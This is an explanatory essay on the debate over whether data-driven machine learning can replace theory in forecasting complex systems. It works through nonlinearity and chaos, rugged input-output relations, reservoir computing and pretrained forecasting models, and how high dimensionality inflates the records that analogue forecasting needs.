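# Nonlinearity, non-locality and high dimensionality as obstacles to big-data prediction in complex systems

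## The claim that data can replace theory, and the reply from complex-systems science

Complex systems such as the atmosphere, a living cell or a financial market are commonly nonlinear, non-local and high-dimensional. Roughly, this means that they respond out of proportion to what acts on them, their distant parts affect one another, and a full description of them takes very many variables. In *Big data* (2019), the computational scientists Sauro Succi and Peter Coveney brought these three properties together as part of a dispute over whether a computer that searches enough records of a system can forecast what it will do without a theory of how it works. The dispute bears on forecasting weather and epidemics, predicting the shapes of proteins and choosing a drug for a patient. The evidence has shifted a good deal since the dispute began.

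The claim that data can replace theory began with "The End of Theory", a 2008 essay in *Wired* by its chief editor, Chris Anderson. *Data science and the art of modelling* (Hosni and Vulpiani, 2018) summarizes his argument. Google had shown that it could rank web pages very usefully without knowing why one was better than another. Anderson argued that science could work the same way. Since all models are wrong anyway, he reasoned, a scientist with petabytes of observations (a petabyte is a million gigabytes) may as well drop the models and let algorithms look for patterns. "Correlation is enough," he wrote. "We can stop looking for models."

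Scientists tend to dismiss the claim that data can replace theory as journalism. Hosni and Vulpiani thought it worth answering because a milder version had appeared in scientific journals. In 2015 the ecologist George Sugihara and colleagues published an "equation-free" method of forecasting ecosystems that selects the relevant variables from past measurements. Sugihara hoped to extend it to finance, neuroscience and genetics.

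### Three ways to make a forecast

A complex system consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour nobody can read off from the parts taken singly. Other definitions are in use; *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) traces the variety to the different systems and interests of the sciences concerned. The fish of the Adriatic will serve as an example. In the 1920s Umberto D'Ancona noticed, in the catches landed at Trieste, Venice and Fiume, that sharks and their relatives had made up a larger share during the First World War, when there was very little fishing. The mathematician Vito Volterra, D'Ancona's future father-in-law, wrote two equations to explain it. With x for the amount of prey fish and y for the amount of predators, they are

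dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = −cy + kxy

The left-hand sides are the rates at which the two amounts change. Prey left alone multiply at rate a, and predators without prey die off at rate c. The terms in xy represent encounters between the two, which reduce the prey and increase the predators, and these product terms make the equations nonlinear. Each pair (x, y) is a point on a plane, which is the system's state space. A state space has one axis for each variable needed to describe the system, so each point is one possible state. This model needs only two axes, but the real Adriatic would need more. A gas of n molecules needs 6n axes, three for the position of each molecule and three for its velocity.

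A theory-based model computes the outcome from stated laws or mechanisms, as Volterra's equations do. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.1, c = 0.5 and k = 0.02, with time in years, and the sea holds 30 units of prey and 8 of predators. Prey then grow by 30 − 24 = 6 units a year and predators by 4.8 − 4 = 0.8. A tenth of a year later there are about 30.6 units of prey and 8.08 of predators. The forecaster puts these values back into the equations and repeats the calculation for as long as desired.

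Purely data-driven prediction uses only recorded cases, with no equations or mechanisms supplied by people. Its simplest form is a search for an analogue, a past state similar enough to the present one that what followed it can serve as a forecast. If there are now 29 units of prey and 8 of predators, the forecaster searches the port records for a year with similar stocks and predicts whatever came next. Machine learning replaces this search with a function, fitted to examples by a computer program, that takes one year's pair of values to the next year's. Neither method requires anyone to specify that sharks eat fish, but some theory still enters through the choice of what to count. Someone who recorded only the prey would find years with identical stocks but different outcomes, because sharks were plentiful in one year and scarce in the other.

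The two methods diverge when conditions change. Suppose that in peacetime boats remove both kinds of fish at a rate of 0.2 a year, which lowers prey growth from 1 to 0.8 and raises predator losses from 0.5 to 0.7. The equilibrium stocks, which are also the averages over a full cycle, are then 35 units of prey and 8 of predators. Without fishing they are 25 and 10, so the predators' share rises from about 19 to 29 per cent. A forecaster with only peacetime records has no analogue for a sea without boats and would have to extrapolate, which means predicting for conditions outside the range of the data that went into a model. Volterra's success is limited evidence for the equations, because Volterra knew about the wartime catches before writing them. Ecology also has no counterpart to Newton's laws. Volterra got the xy terms by analogy with colliding molecules, and a model based on a bad analogy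 can be extrapolated just as easily but will give the wrong answer.

A hybrid method predicts from both recorded data and theory. For example, one could keep Volterra's equations and train a program on their past errors to correct the next forecast. Hybrid and theory-based models differ in degree, because even Volterra's equations need a, b, c and k to be estimated from catches. In environmental science, according to *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026), the mechanistic model commonly supplies the slow trends and the data-driven part supplies the fast detail.

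There is some evidence that combining data with a model improves forecasts. Sanjuán (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Chaos, Prediction and Understanding in Science*, describes work by the physicist Edward Ott and colleagues on a standard chaotic equation. A chaotic system follows fixed laws, but tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. The researchers' program forecast the system for eight Lyapunov times from data alone, and for twelve when they added a model. The data came from a solution of the equation itself, so they were much cleaner than data from a real system such as a fish market.

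### The replies to Anderson

In *Big data need big theory too*, Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield (2016) replied to the claim that data can replace theory, focusing on biology and medicine. They wrote that machine-learning algorithms "merely fit model forms to data", and so may interpolate well between known cases but fail outside them. They also argued that even enormous biological datasets are tiny compared with the number of possible states of a cell or a patient. They proposed using theory to decide which data to collect. Physicists at CERN needed petabytes of data to find the Higgs boson, but they knew what to look for from the Standard Model of particle physics.

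One of their examples supports Anderson's side more than their own. In the 1990s Coveney and colleagues trained a neural network to predict, from infrared spectra of cement powder, how long a slurry would take to thicken. It worked well enough to become a commercial service, but it taught them nothing about the mechanism. Their complaint about the lack of understanding is fair, but the network still forecast the behavior of a messy material successfully without any theory of the chemistry.

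Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, considered only prediction. They pointed out that forecasting from the past alone assumes that similar states lead to similar outcomes and that a system will keep behaving as it has, though advocates of the method seldom state these assumptions. Even when both hold, the forecaster must find a similar state in the record, and the length of record needed grows exponentially with the number of variables that matter. The method works when that number is small, as with tides, which are chaotic but which people predict successfully from past tides.

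Succi and Coveney's paper is the broadest of the replies. Against what they call the boldest claims of big data they set four assertions:

1. Events in complex systems influence later events, so their statistics do not generally follow the bell curve, and extremes are common.
2. No data are big enough for a system that is strongly sensitive to inaccuracies in the data.
3. Correlation does not imply causation, and the link between the two becomes exponentially fainter as the data grow.
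4. In a world of finite capacity, too much data is as bad as none, because new data add less and less information and may contradict the old.

The reply from complex-systems science also lists three barriers to big-data prediction. Nonlinearity means that a system's response is not proportional to its cause, as in the familiar image of a butterfly in Cuba setting off a hurricane in Miami. Non-locality means that interactions weaken so slowly with distance that one must account for the effect of every part on every other, as with gravity among many bodies. "Hyper-dimensions" means that the state space of most problems has far more than the three dimensions people can picture. An ordinary quantity of matter, for example, has some 6 × 10²³ particles, each with six variables.

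### What one may want to predict

"Prediction" in all these papers covers three tasks. The first is to predict the exact future course of a system, such as how many sharks there will be off Trieste next June or whether it will rain on Thursday. The second is to predict its long-run statistics, such as the average share of sharks over twenty years or the frequency of floods. The third is to predict the output of a fixed input-output relation, in which the same input always gives the same output and time plays no role. The best-known example is predicting the shape into which a protein folds from the sequence of its amino acids.

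Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can predict a system's exact course, even with the right equations, because nobody measures the starting state perfectly. The system's long-run statistics can still be predictable. Physicists have relied on this since Josiah Willard Gibbs, who worked with the probability that a gas would be in a given range of states rather than trying to predict its exact state. Tucny, Durve and Succi (2025) write in *Is the end of Insight in sight?* that "Dynamics is notoriously much harder to capture than statistics". Statistical prediction can also be difficult, because extreme events make averages settle slowly and, as Tucny and colleagues explain, non-locality can blur the separation between slow and fast variables that makes statistical physics work.

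In a fixed input-output relation, errors don't grow with time, but prediction can fail if similar inputs give very different outputs. Coveney and colleagues gave the example of drug molecules, whose potency can change dramatically with a tiny change in structure. High dimensionality can undermine all three tasks, because each requires generalizing from recorded cases to new ones.

People often talk past each other because they confuse predicting a fixed relation with predicting how a system changes over time. Succi and Coveney listed weather forecasting and protein folding together as outstanding problems that remained very hard. AlphaFold, a machine-learning system from DeepMind, then predicted protein shapes from sequences so well that two of its makers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Hansen and Succi (2026), in *A new kind of science*, call it a tour de force but deny that it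 solves protein folding, because it gives the final shape and not the trajectory by which the chain reaches it. They are right about the distinction, but in drawing it they also concede that the data-driven method succeeded at predicting the fixed relation between sequence and shape, which is what many biologists wanted.

### Barriers to theory, or to data?

Succi and Coveney's 2019 argument is ambiguous about whether the three barriers obstruct theory or data. The barriers appear late in the paper, in a part on what big data (BD) may be good for once the exaggerated claims are set aside. Succi and Coveney introduce them by asking how "BD might assist with the struggle of the human mind" to overcome them, which treats them as barriers to theory that data might help with. But they go on to treat the barriers as obstacles to using data. A few lines later, they write that the fractal nature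 of many nonlinear systems, meaning structure at every scale, "utterly defies any notion of the smooth mappings" on which machine learning rests. They also see "absolutely no chance" for machine learning in computing the electronic structure of molecules, because there are too few solved examples to learn from.

Both may be true, but a feature that hampers equations and data alike is no reason to prefer equations. An answer to Anderson needs a feature that hurts data-driven forecasting more. Chaos does not qualify, since Hosni and Vulpiani say it is unavoidable even when the laws are known. They attribute the special weakness of data-only forecasting to the number of variables. Ruggedness might qualify, because a solver works out each case afresh, while a fitted curve has to infer unknown cases from known ones. Non-locality, as Succi and Coveney present it, mainly hurts simulation, because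 the work of computing all the pairwise interactions grows with the square of the number of bodies.

Readers mostly took the paper as an attack on data. *Perspective*, a 2019 essay on the scientific method, presents it as a refutation of big-data claims that addresses the theories underlying machine learning. Sanjuán likewise lists nonlinearity, non-locality and high dimensionality as "obstacles" that require such claims to be revised, and adds that Succi and Coveney defend a hybrid method. In *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* (2021), Coveney and Highfield argue that much the same features make it hard to get reproducible results from computers, with or without machine learning.

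Succi's own position then changed. In 2019 he and Coveney called machine learning "glorified curve fitting", although they suspected, without proof, that it succeeds where many different settings of a network happen to work about equally well. By 2025 Tucny, Durve and Succi wrote that it "no longer appears tenable" to dismiss it as a "glorified interpolator". They called the three features "boosters of Complexity" and credited machine learning with "remarkable proficiency" on problems that resist conventional modelling. They saw no clear evidence that it systematically beats established methods on nonlinearity, and they saw promise on non-locality. On high dimensionality they thought it excels, because the states that matter occupy tiny regions of the state space and training is good at finding them. In 2026 Hansen and Succi made this last point the centre of their case for combining machine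 learning with physical simulation, though high dimensionality had been the critics' strongest argument against relying on data in 2017.

Coveney's position has changed less. In *Artificial Intelligence Must Be Made More Scientific*, Coveney and Highfield (2024) call AlphaFold a "glorified look-up table" and argue that trained systems often fail on new datasets because they are then extrapolating. They grant that neural networks make a wide range of nonlinear predictions. They also discuss networks that learn the energies of molecules, a task similar to the one given "absolutely no chance" five years earlier, and now object that nobody can say how uncertain the answers are. They too see combining machine learning with physics, which they call "Big AI", as part of the way forward.

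Recent work has weakened the doubt that Tucny and colleagues expressed about nonlinear systems. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) describes programs that treat fluid simulation, a highly nonlinear problem, as statistical prediction in many dimensions. With massive training sets, they are often more accurate than traditional numerical solvers, even though they contain no explicit laws of fluid motion. That is closer to what Anderson promised than any of the critics expected, although such programs commonly learn from data produced by physics-based simulations.

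## Nonlinearity: growing errors and rugged relations

Succi and Coveney make two arguments against forecasting from data based on nonlinearity, the first of the three barriers. The first is that in chaotic systems, small errors in the data grow until the forecast is worthless. The second is that the relation between causes and outcomes may be too jagged for a curve fitted to examples to capture. The critics often treat these as one argument, but they have different consequences.

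### What nonlinearity is and what it is not

A rule f is linear if f(ax + by) = af(x) + bf(y) for any inputs x and y and any numbers a and b. Scaling the input scales the output by the same factor, and the effect of two inputs together is the sum of their separate effects. Any other rule is nonlinear. In Volterra's equations, prey left alone grow at a rate proportional to their number, which is linear, but the rate at which predators eat them is nonlinear. With 30 units of prey and 8 of predators, the predators eat 24 units a year. With twice as many of both, they eat 96, whereas a linear rule would give 48.

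A nonlinear system can be predictable. Succi and Coveney discuss the logistic equation, dx/dt = ax − bx², for a population that competes for limited food. Growth slows as the population rises and stops at a/b, whatever the starting number. Forecasts that start from different initial populations therefore converge over time.

Chaos requires errors to grow while the system stays within bounds. The linear rule x → 2x doubles an error at every step, but it also doubles x, so a forecast that starts off by 1 per cent stays off by 1 per cent. In a chaotic system, the quantity stays within a fixed range while the error grows until it is as large as that range. No linear rule for a finite number of variables can do this, so chaos implies nonlinearity, but not every nonlinear system is chaotic.

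Chaos also differs from randomness, because a chaotic law always gives the same future from exactly the same start. A system doesn't have to be complicated to be chaotic. The chaotic rule in the next example has one variable and fits on one line, whereas an electrical network with a million linear components is easy to forecast.

### The forecast horizon

Suppose a forecaster knows the present state of a chaotic system with an error ε₀. While the error is small it grows on average as ε₀e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the inverse of the Lyapunov time. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value the forecaster will tolerate, Δ. Setting ε₀e^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

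T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε₀)

Because the length of the forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, halving that error adds the same fixed amount of time however good the data already are.

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), makes this concrete. It takes a number between 0 and 1 and returns another. If one writes x as sin²θ, the rule gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle θ, together with any error in it, and λ is ln 2 per step. The error in x itself doubles only on average. Here are two runs whose starting values differ by 0.001:

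| Step | Start at 0.300 | Start at 0.301 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 |

At the third step the difference shrinks, because the rule is nearly flat around x = 0.5. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives log₂(0.1/0.001), or about 7 steps, which is what the table shows. A starting error of 0.000001 gives about 17. Data a thousand times more precise therefore buy ten more steps, and the next ten cost another factor of a thousand. If the precision has to come from averaging repeated readings, whose error falls with the square root of their number, ten steps cost a million times as many readings. This is the sound core of Succi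 and Coveney's assertion that no data are big enough for a system strongly sensitive to inaccuracies. (The atmosphere may be worse than the formula suggests, since errors in its small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems.)

### Chaos limits equations as well

The formula applies to forecasts made from equations and to those made from records, so chaos limits both, as Hosni and Vulpiani pointed out.

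Growing errors limit simulations of the Lorenz equations, three coupled equations that researchers use as a standard test of chaos. Hurley and Shaheen (2025), in *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system*, compared several standard numerical solvers set to an accuracy of about one part in a trillion. The solvers agreed for only 30 to 40 Lyapunov times. Beyond that, different solvers give different answers for the same equations and starting point.

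Data-driven forecasts have an additional source of error because the program only approximates the law, so it makes a mistake at the first step even when the starting state is exact. The experiment by Ott's group, mentioned earlier, was designed to measure how much this worsens the forecast.

Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, used the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, a model of a flickering flame front whose solution is a wavy line that changes chaotically in time. They solved the equation on 512 points around a ring and recorded 70,000 time steps, or about 1,600 Lyapunov times. They then used the record to train a reservoir computer, a large random network whose internal connections never change. Its nodes respond to the input and to their own previous values, so they retain some information about the recent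 past. Training uses linear regression to adjust only the output weights, so that the output matches the next state of the system. To forecast, the program feeds each output back in as the next input.

One network for the whole ring would have been too large to train, so Pathak and colleagues used 64 reservoirs of 5,000 nodes. Each reservoir predicted eight neighbouring points and took as input those points and six more on either side. This works because points on the ring affect only their neighbours over a short time step. The forecast stayed accurate for about eight Lyapunov times.

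They then ran the true equation from the reservoirs' output at the moment the forecast began, including whatever error it contained. The equation's forecast stayed accurate only slightly longer than the reservoirs' forecast. The program had learned the law so well that almost all the later error came from the initial error.

One Lyapunov time is not the limit of prediction, so Sanjuán was wrong to read the result as a forecast eight times longer than previous methods allowed. By the formula, predicting eight Lyapunov times ahead requires a starting error about 3,000 times smaller than the tolerated one, and a clean record from a computed solution easily provides that. The experiment did not exceed the limit that chaos sets on any forecast, but it showed that a program without the equations can come close to it, which is more damaging to the critics' case.

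Hurley and Shaheen found much the same for the Lorenz equations. Their reservoir's error grew at a rate within 3 per cent of that of the true equations started from the reservoir's first prediction. The reservoir's forecast horizon was about 70 per cent as long, because its error jumped during the first few steps. On noise-free data, the best forecasts lasted more than 30 Lyapunov times. A forecast that long needs a starting error about ten trillion times smaller than the tolerated error, and no instrument will measure a real system that precisely. If the measurement error is a thousandth of the tolerated error, the true equations give a horizon of about seven Lyapunov times, which a learned model can at best match.

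Prediction horizons for the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation have continued to lengthen. *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos by combining parallel reservoir computing* (2025) reports about ten Lyapunov times after compressing the input to each reservoir, compared with fewer than five for a single large reservoir. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) reports 11.9 on a small version of the system, compared with 2.4 for an ordinary reservoir. The two papers use different system sizes and tolerances, so their figures cannot be compared directly.

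A program may also reproduce a system's long-run statistics after its forecast of the exact course has failed. In *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017), a reservoir computer followed the true flame front for about five Lyapunov times and then diverged from it, but its waves still had the right long-run behaviour.

### Rugged relations

The second argument concerns the shape of the relation between inputs and outcome, which Coveney and colleagues illustrated in 2016 with three landscapes. Position on the ground represents two input variables, and height represents the outcome. One landscape has smooth hills, one is fractal and looks equally rough at any magnification, and one is almost flat except for a few isolated spikes or holes. They expected machine learning to do well on the smooth landscape within the range of its training data,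 and to fail on the other two unless the data were impossibly dense.

They suggested a golf course as the flat landscape, where random measurements of height are unlikely to reveal the holes. A golf hole is 10.8 centimetres across, so eighteen of them cover about a sixth of a square metre. On a 60-hectare course, a surveyor would need to measure about 3.6 million random points, on average, to hit a hole once.

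Succi and Coveney reprinted the landscapes and used them to show how inputs relate to outcomes in the world. They also used them to show the surface that a network descends during training, where position represents the network's weights and height its error on the examples. They feared that if this surface is rugged, small inaccuracies in the data would lead training to the wrong weights. The two concerns are separate, because a network may have a rugged training surface while learning a smooth relation. The argument about nonlinear systems depends on the first use.

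Fractal relations occur in simple physical systems. One example is a pendulum with an iron bob that swings above three magnets until friction brings it to rest near one of them. The starting positions that lead to a given magnet form that magnet's basin of attraction. Close to each magnet the basins are solid patches, but elsewhere they interleave in ever finer strips, because the bob wanders erratically before it settles. *Catch-22s of reservoir computing* (2022) uses the pendulum as a model case. Its laws are simple and four numbers describe its state, yet its destination is hard to predict. Strictly, the boundary between the basins only resembles a fractal, and how closely it does so depends on the height of the pendulum.

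Researchers measure this kind of unpredictability with an uncertainty exponent, u. If the starting position has an error ε, the fraction of starts whose destination is uncertain is proportional to ε^u. For a smooth boundary u is 1, so an error ten times smaller cuts the uncertain fraction to a tenth, but for a fractal boundary u is smaller and the same improvement helps less. *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons* (2025) reports an extreme case in a mathematical model of connected nerve cells, where cutting the uncertain fraction to a tenth requires an error 10^5.6, or about 400,000, times smaller. Prediction is even harder in a riddled basin, where every start that leads to one outcome has starts that lead to another arbitrarily close by, so no gain in precision makes prediction reliable. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability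 and reproducibility* (2025) derives such basins for the training of a small neural network, where the starting point is the network's initial weights and the destination is what it ends up learning.

### A smooth step and a jagged outcome

In a system that evolves in time, the map over one short step can be smooth even where the long-run outcome is not. Succi and Coveney's conclusion that machine learning fails on fractal systems because it relies on smooth mappings therefore does not follow for such systems.

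The logistic map again provides an example. Its single step is a smooth parabola, but each further step doubles the number of humps, so the curve relating the starting value to the value twenty steps later has 524,288 humps between 0 and 1. Learning this twenty-step relation directly from examples would take at least one example per hump. Learning the single step and applying it twenty times would take very few examples, but the small error in the learned parabola would double at each step. This approach therefore replaces the rugged relation with the problem of growing errors, which also affects theory-based models.

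*Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) tested this in practice on the pendulum, training a reservoir computer only on swings that ended at the same magnet. The reservoir then predicted the basins of the other two magnets, which were absent from its training data. It needed more training swings, a larger network and longer observation of each new swing than it did for a simpler system. Even a variant with a strong built-in assumption about the form of the equations needs frequent measurements to get the basins right. Still, a purely data-driven method predicted unseen outcomes on the kind of landscape that Coveney and colleagues thought hopeless.

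This approach has two limits. Some systems change abruptly even over a short step, as when a ball hits a wall or a circuit breaker trips. And a fixed input-output relation, such as that between a drug's structure and its potency, has no steps, so a learner must fit the rugged relation directly.

Neural networks can easily represent steep functions. A common type of unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. Subtracting one such unit from another, max(0, kx) − max(0, kx − 1), gives a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a width of 1/k, which is practically a cliff when k is a million. The difficulty is learning where to put the cliff, because if no example falls near it or inside the golf hole, nothing in the data distinguishes the true landscape from a flat one. A theory-based model has an advantage here because it works out each case afresh, but only when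 the landscape is rugged and the samples are sparse.

### Models trained on many chaotic systems

In the experiments described so far, a program learned each system from a long record of that system. Since 2025 several groups have trained a single network on many systems and used it to forecast others. For *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) began with 129 known chaotic systems, altered their parameters at random, coupled them in pairs and kept the combinations that remained chaotic. This produced about 20,000 systems for training. They held back twenty of the original systems and all the systems derived from them, which gave 9,300 for testing.

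Without further training, Panda forecast unfamiliar systems from short stretches of data better than general-purpose forecasting models did. It also worked on laboratory recordings of a double pendulum, a crawling worm's posture and networks of 28 electronic oscillators. These recordings contained noise and gaps that the simulations did not. Panda could also forecast the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky flame front, though its training systems had only a few variables each.

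Lai and colleagues also varied the training data while holding its total amount constant, from 156 systems with 128 starting points each to 20,000 systems with one starting point each. The error on new systems fell as the number of distinct systems rose. This result is useful for the debate over big data because it separates the effect of variety from that of volume.

Panda's long forecasts eventually drift towards the average, a common fault in networks trained to minimize short-term error. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, aimed to reproduce the long-term statistics instead. Their model, DynaMix, has about 10,000 parameters, against Panda's 21 million, and was trained on only 34 simulated systems. On 54 new ones it reproduced long-run behaviour better than Panda and the general-purpose models. For the Lorenz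 equations, errors in DynaMix's output grew with an exponent of 0.96, close to the true 0.87. For Chronos, a general-purpose model, the exponent was 0.02, so its output was nearly periodic. DynaMix also did well on recordings of brain activity, but Chronos did better on hourly road traffic.

Hemmer and Durstewitz trace Chronos's failure partly to its copying stretches of the record it has just received. Copying is a surprisingly strong short-term method, though, and *Context parroting* (2025) reports that it outperforms pretrained general-purpose models on chaotic systems. Copying what followed a similar stretch is essentially forecasting by analogue, and a good analogue is often available for systems with few variables. A pretrained model should therefore beat this simple method before anyone claims that it has learned something deep about dynamics.

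Whether such models count as data-driven is debatable. They are not given the equations of the system they forecast, but their training records come from equations that people wrote or a program recombined. *ChaosNexus* (2025) reports that a network pretrained on synthetic chaotic systems forecast a set of weather records better than competing models that had trained on up to 473,000 samples of those records.

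### Conditions absent from the training data

The critics' most serious charge was that learned models fail outside the conditions in their training data. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026) tested this on systems that collapse when some condition crosses a threshold. One was a food chain with a resource, a consumer and a predator. When K, the amount of the resource that the environment can support, rises past about 0.99976, the populations stop fluctuating chaotically and crash.

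They trained reservoir computers and Transformers on records at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, all on the safe side, and supplied the value of K as an additional input. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, computes the next value from a window of previous ones. Both kinds of network learned the safe regimes well enough to forecast them for several Lyapunov times. At K = 1.0, the reservoir computers forecast the crash, while the Transformers still forecast the oscillations seen in training.

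To check that this result was not due to chance, Zhai and colleagues trained 50 networks of each kind and ran each from 20 starting points, raising K step by step. They did the same for models of an electrical grid and of laser light in a cavity. The reservoir computers predicted a collapse every time and put the food chain's threshold at 0.99986, almost exactly right. The Transformers predicted a collapse in 38 per cent of the food-chain runs, and then only around K = 1.15. They predicted almost no collapses in the other two systems. The Transformers used about a million training points and took over an hour to train, while the reservoir computers used at most ten thousand points and took about a second. Pretrained models did not do well either.

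Zhai and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A reservoir computer is itself a system that evolves in time, so a change in K can alter its whole behaviour, including whether it has a stable pattern to settle into. A Transformer learns which values tend to follow which, so a change in K can act as a minor adjustment to a pattern it has already learned. If this is right, whether a learned model can extrapolate depends on its design and has little to do with the amount of data.

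The reservoirs' success, however, depended on someone knowing that K was the condition that mattered, measuring it and feeding it in. The test value was also only about 1 per cent beyond the training range. The equivalent in the Adriatic would be to train on records from several levels of fishing, each labelled with the amount of fishing, and forecast for a level slightly lower than any of them. A forecaster without the labels would do much worse, because just past the threshold the populations in the food chain keep rising and falling as before for a while, with little warning in the record until the predators die out.

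## High dimensionality: how much past data a forecast would need

The programs that came closest to the limit set by chaos predicted either systems with few variables or small pieces of larger ones. Hosni and Vulpiani's main argument against data-only forecasting is that it breaks down as the number of variables grows. They quantify this by calculating how long a record must be before it is likely to contain a good analogue.

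### The wait for an analogue

Until about the First World War, weather forecasters worked largely by analogue, comparing the day's map with similar maps they remembered (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012, *The prediction of future from the past*). In 1969, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched for analogues systematically. He used five years of twice-daily heights of three pressure surfaces, at about 1,000 points over the Northern Hemisphere, and looked for similar days to see how fast the weather diverged afterwards. He found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones" (Platzer, Yiou and colleagues, 2021, *Probability distributions for analog-to-target distances*).

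In 1890 Henri Poincaré proved that a frictionless deterministic system confined to a bounded range of states will, from almost any starting state, return as close as one likes to where it began. The result extends to systems with friction once they have settled onto their attractor, the set of states they keep visiting in the long run. A long enough record will therefore contain a good analogue, a past state close to the present one, but the theorem gives no estimate of the length needed.

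The mathematician Mark Kac supplied the time in 1947. By Kac's lemma, the average time between visits to a region of the state space is one divided by the probability of finding the system there. If a system spends 1 per cent of its time in a region, a record of 1,000 states contains about ten visits, and they are about 100 records apart on average. (The lemma assumes that one long history eventually samples every kind of state in its long-run proportion, a property known as ergodicity.)

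Suppose a match must be right to within a fraction ε of the range of each variable. If the states fill that range evenly, one variable matches with probability ε, two with probability ε², and D variables with probability ε^D. The average wait for a match is therefore ε^(−D) records. This exponential growth with D is known as the curse of dimensionality. The table assumes a precision of 5 per cent and one record every six hours. Its last column inverts the formula to give the closest match to expect in forty years of such records, about 58,000 in all.

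| Dimension D | Records needed | Time to collect them | Closest match in forty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 days | 0.002% |
| 3 | 8,000 | 5.5 years | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 2,200 years | 11% |
| 10 | 10¹³ | 7 billion years | 33% |
| 20 | 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²² years | 58% |

With ten dimensions, even a record begun when the Earth formed would still be too short. Collecting data faster hardly helps. Platzer and colleagues derived a typical distance of about (k/L)^(1/D) to the k-th best analogue in a record of L states, where D is the number of dimensions. Ten times as many records bring the best match about three times closer in two dimensions, but only 11 per cent closer in twenty. In twenty dimensions, the thirtieth-best analogue is only about a fifth farther away than the best, so the many matches in a large archive are all about equally poor.

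An answer to Anderson needs to rest on high dimensionality, which hinders forecasting from past data far more than forecasting from equations. A forecaster who knows the laws of a system needs one accurate measurement of its present state, and past measurements add little, as Baldovin, Cecconi and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Role of Data in Model Building and Prediction*. More variables make the equations slower to solve, but the work doesn't usually grow exponentially.

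### Which dimension counts

The D in the formula is the dimension of the attractor, which can be much smaller than the number of recorded variables. Cecconi and colleagues showed this with another of Lorenz's models, a simplified model of the atmosphere in which each variable is a quantity at one point on a circle of latitude. With 21 variables the attractor has a dimension of about 3.1, and with 20 variables about 6.6. Dimension usually rises with the number of variables, but they chose this unusual case to separate the two. For a match within 1 per cent, a record of about 100 states was enough at dimension 3.1, while ten million were too few at 6.6. Hosni and Vulpiani put the requirement at dimension 6.6 at a billion or more, presumably by extending the trend.

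These figures don't match ε^(−D), which gives over a million records for dimension 3.1. The law determines how fast the data requirement grows as precision improves, but the constant in front depends on the system and on how one measures distance. The seven billion years in the table are therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate at best.

Even the growth rate is hard to confirm exactly. *Contraction versus Recurrence* (Popovich, 2026) measured the wait for a match in the three Lorenz equations, whose attractor has a dimension of about 2.05. Matches within 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 standard deviations took 222, 607 and 1,636 steps on average, so each halving of the tolerance multiplied the wait by 2.7, whereas the formula predicts 4.1. A longer run with smaller tolerances gave exponents of 1.8 and 1.96 for two sets of starting points, still below the predicted 2.05. Popovich attributes the remaining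 gap to the run's finite length and how it was sampled.

The meteorologist Huug van den Dool calculated in 1994 that two atmospheric flow patterns over the Northern Hemisphere would match to within observational error only once in about 10³⁰ years. If that error is 5 per cent, such a wait corresponds to about 25 dimensions. *Prediction and Inference* puts the atmosphere's dimension much higher, at a thousand to ten thousand. The two estimates are compatible if they refer to different levels of detail, since the large-scale flow over a hemisphere has far fewer independent parts than all the air in it.

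Meteorologists have responded by reducing the number of dimensions in which they search for past matches. According to the American Meteorological Society's Glossary of Meteorology, close analogues are unlikely except for a single variable within a radius of about 1,000 kilometres, or when no more than about three degrees of freedom remain. This is consistent with the table, where forty years of records support fewer than four dimensions at 5 per cent precision. Platzer and colleagues report that researchers now routinely reduce the number of variables before searching, then use a few tens of analogues instead of one. The past cases used to forecast El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, still have widely differing outcomes. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren't the Key to Predicting the Current Case* attributes this to the lack of close matches, and adds that any rule for choosing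 cases leaves out something relevant.

### Reconstructing a system from one measurement

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows every variable that matters, though this is rarely the case. In 1981 the Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved that the history of one measurement can stand in for the missing variables. For example, a record of prey in the Adriatic might stand in for a count of its sharks.

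Volterra's equations show how. With the earlier numbers, 30 units of prey change at a rate of 30 − 3y units a year when there are y units of predators. If the prey are growing by 6 units a year, there must be 8 units of predators, and if they are shrinking by 6 a year, there must be 12. Two successive counts of prey can therefore replace one count of prey and one of predators. A forecaster can use this without knowing the equations, by searching the record for a year in which the prey stock and its recent change were both similar to the current ones.

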